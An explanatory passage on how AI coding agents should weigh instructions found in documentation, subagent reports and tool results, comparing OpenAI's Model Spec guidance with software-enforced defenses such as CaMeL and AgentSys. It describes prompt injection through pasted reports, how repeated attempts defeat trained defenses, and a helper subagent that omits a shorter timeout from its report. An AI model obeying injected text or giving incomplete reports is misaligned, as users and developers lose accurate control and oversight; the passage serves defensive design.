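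Users and developers can delegate authority to such text, sometimes without saying so. When a user asks for a new feature, OpenAI expects a coding model to follow relevant instructions in the project's documentation files. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low risk, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. The same guidance would presumably cover a planning subagent's advice, since a user who asks for a plan expects the main model to use it. If the subagent advised deleting the compatibility layer and the main model could not easily restore it, the main model would then need to ask the user first.

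A report's authority can also depend on the harness. If the harness pastes the report into a user message as plain text, the main model may mistake an instruction in it for the user's. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks or in a structured format such as JSON. The model should also try to recognize unmarked text from outside, but OpenAI warns that this can be extremely difficult. When the main model delegates work, the Spec requires it to keep subagents within the limits the user agreed to and to make sure they stop when asked.

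OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the authority of tool results.

These rules mainly concern commands. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. A false statement is not an instruction, so a main model could follow the ranking perfectly and still act on the falsehood.

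### Trained rules and software limits

A published rule affects a model's behavior only as far as training succeeds, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A software limit applies whether or not the model follows the rule. If a CaMeL policy prohibits sending a file to an unknown address, the interpreter will block the message no matter how convincing the helper's report was.

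The difference between trained rules and software rules matters most when an attacker can keep trying. A correctly written software rule gives the same result every time, but if a trained rule fails in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison argues that in application security, a defense that stops 99% of attacks is a failure because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

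Software can enforce only the rules a developer has managed to define. A program can easily check that a recipient is on a list, but not that a summary includes every important warning. A well-trained model, however, might notice that a summary of a major release mentions no changed settings and decide to open the guide. Training also seems to work fairly well against overt commands, which failed in Wang and Mannby's tests.

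Real systems usually combine software rules with model judgment, which can make a protection look firmer than it is. In AgentSys, software keeps raw tool results away from the main model and checks the format of replies, but models decide which tools can change things, whether a helper's action fits the user's request, and which text to delete. Its 0.8% attack rate therefore depends partly on those decisions being correct. CaMeL enforces its rules in software, but a model writes the program and may misunderstand the request. A tired user can also approve an action that the rules would otherwise block.

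In the library update, the harness could download packages only from the official registry, accept only function names that exist in the code, and require a person's approval before the main model deletes anything. None of these limits would reveal that the helper had left out the shorter timeout. The main model could discover the shorter timeout by reading the migration guide itself or by running a test with a slow request.
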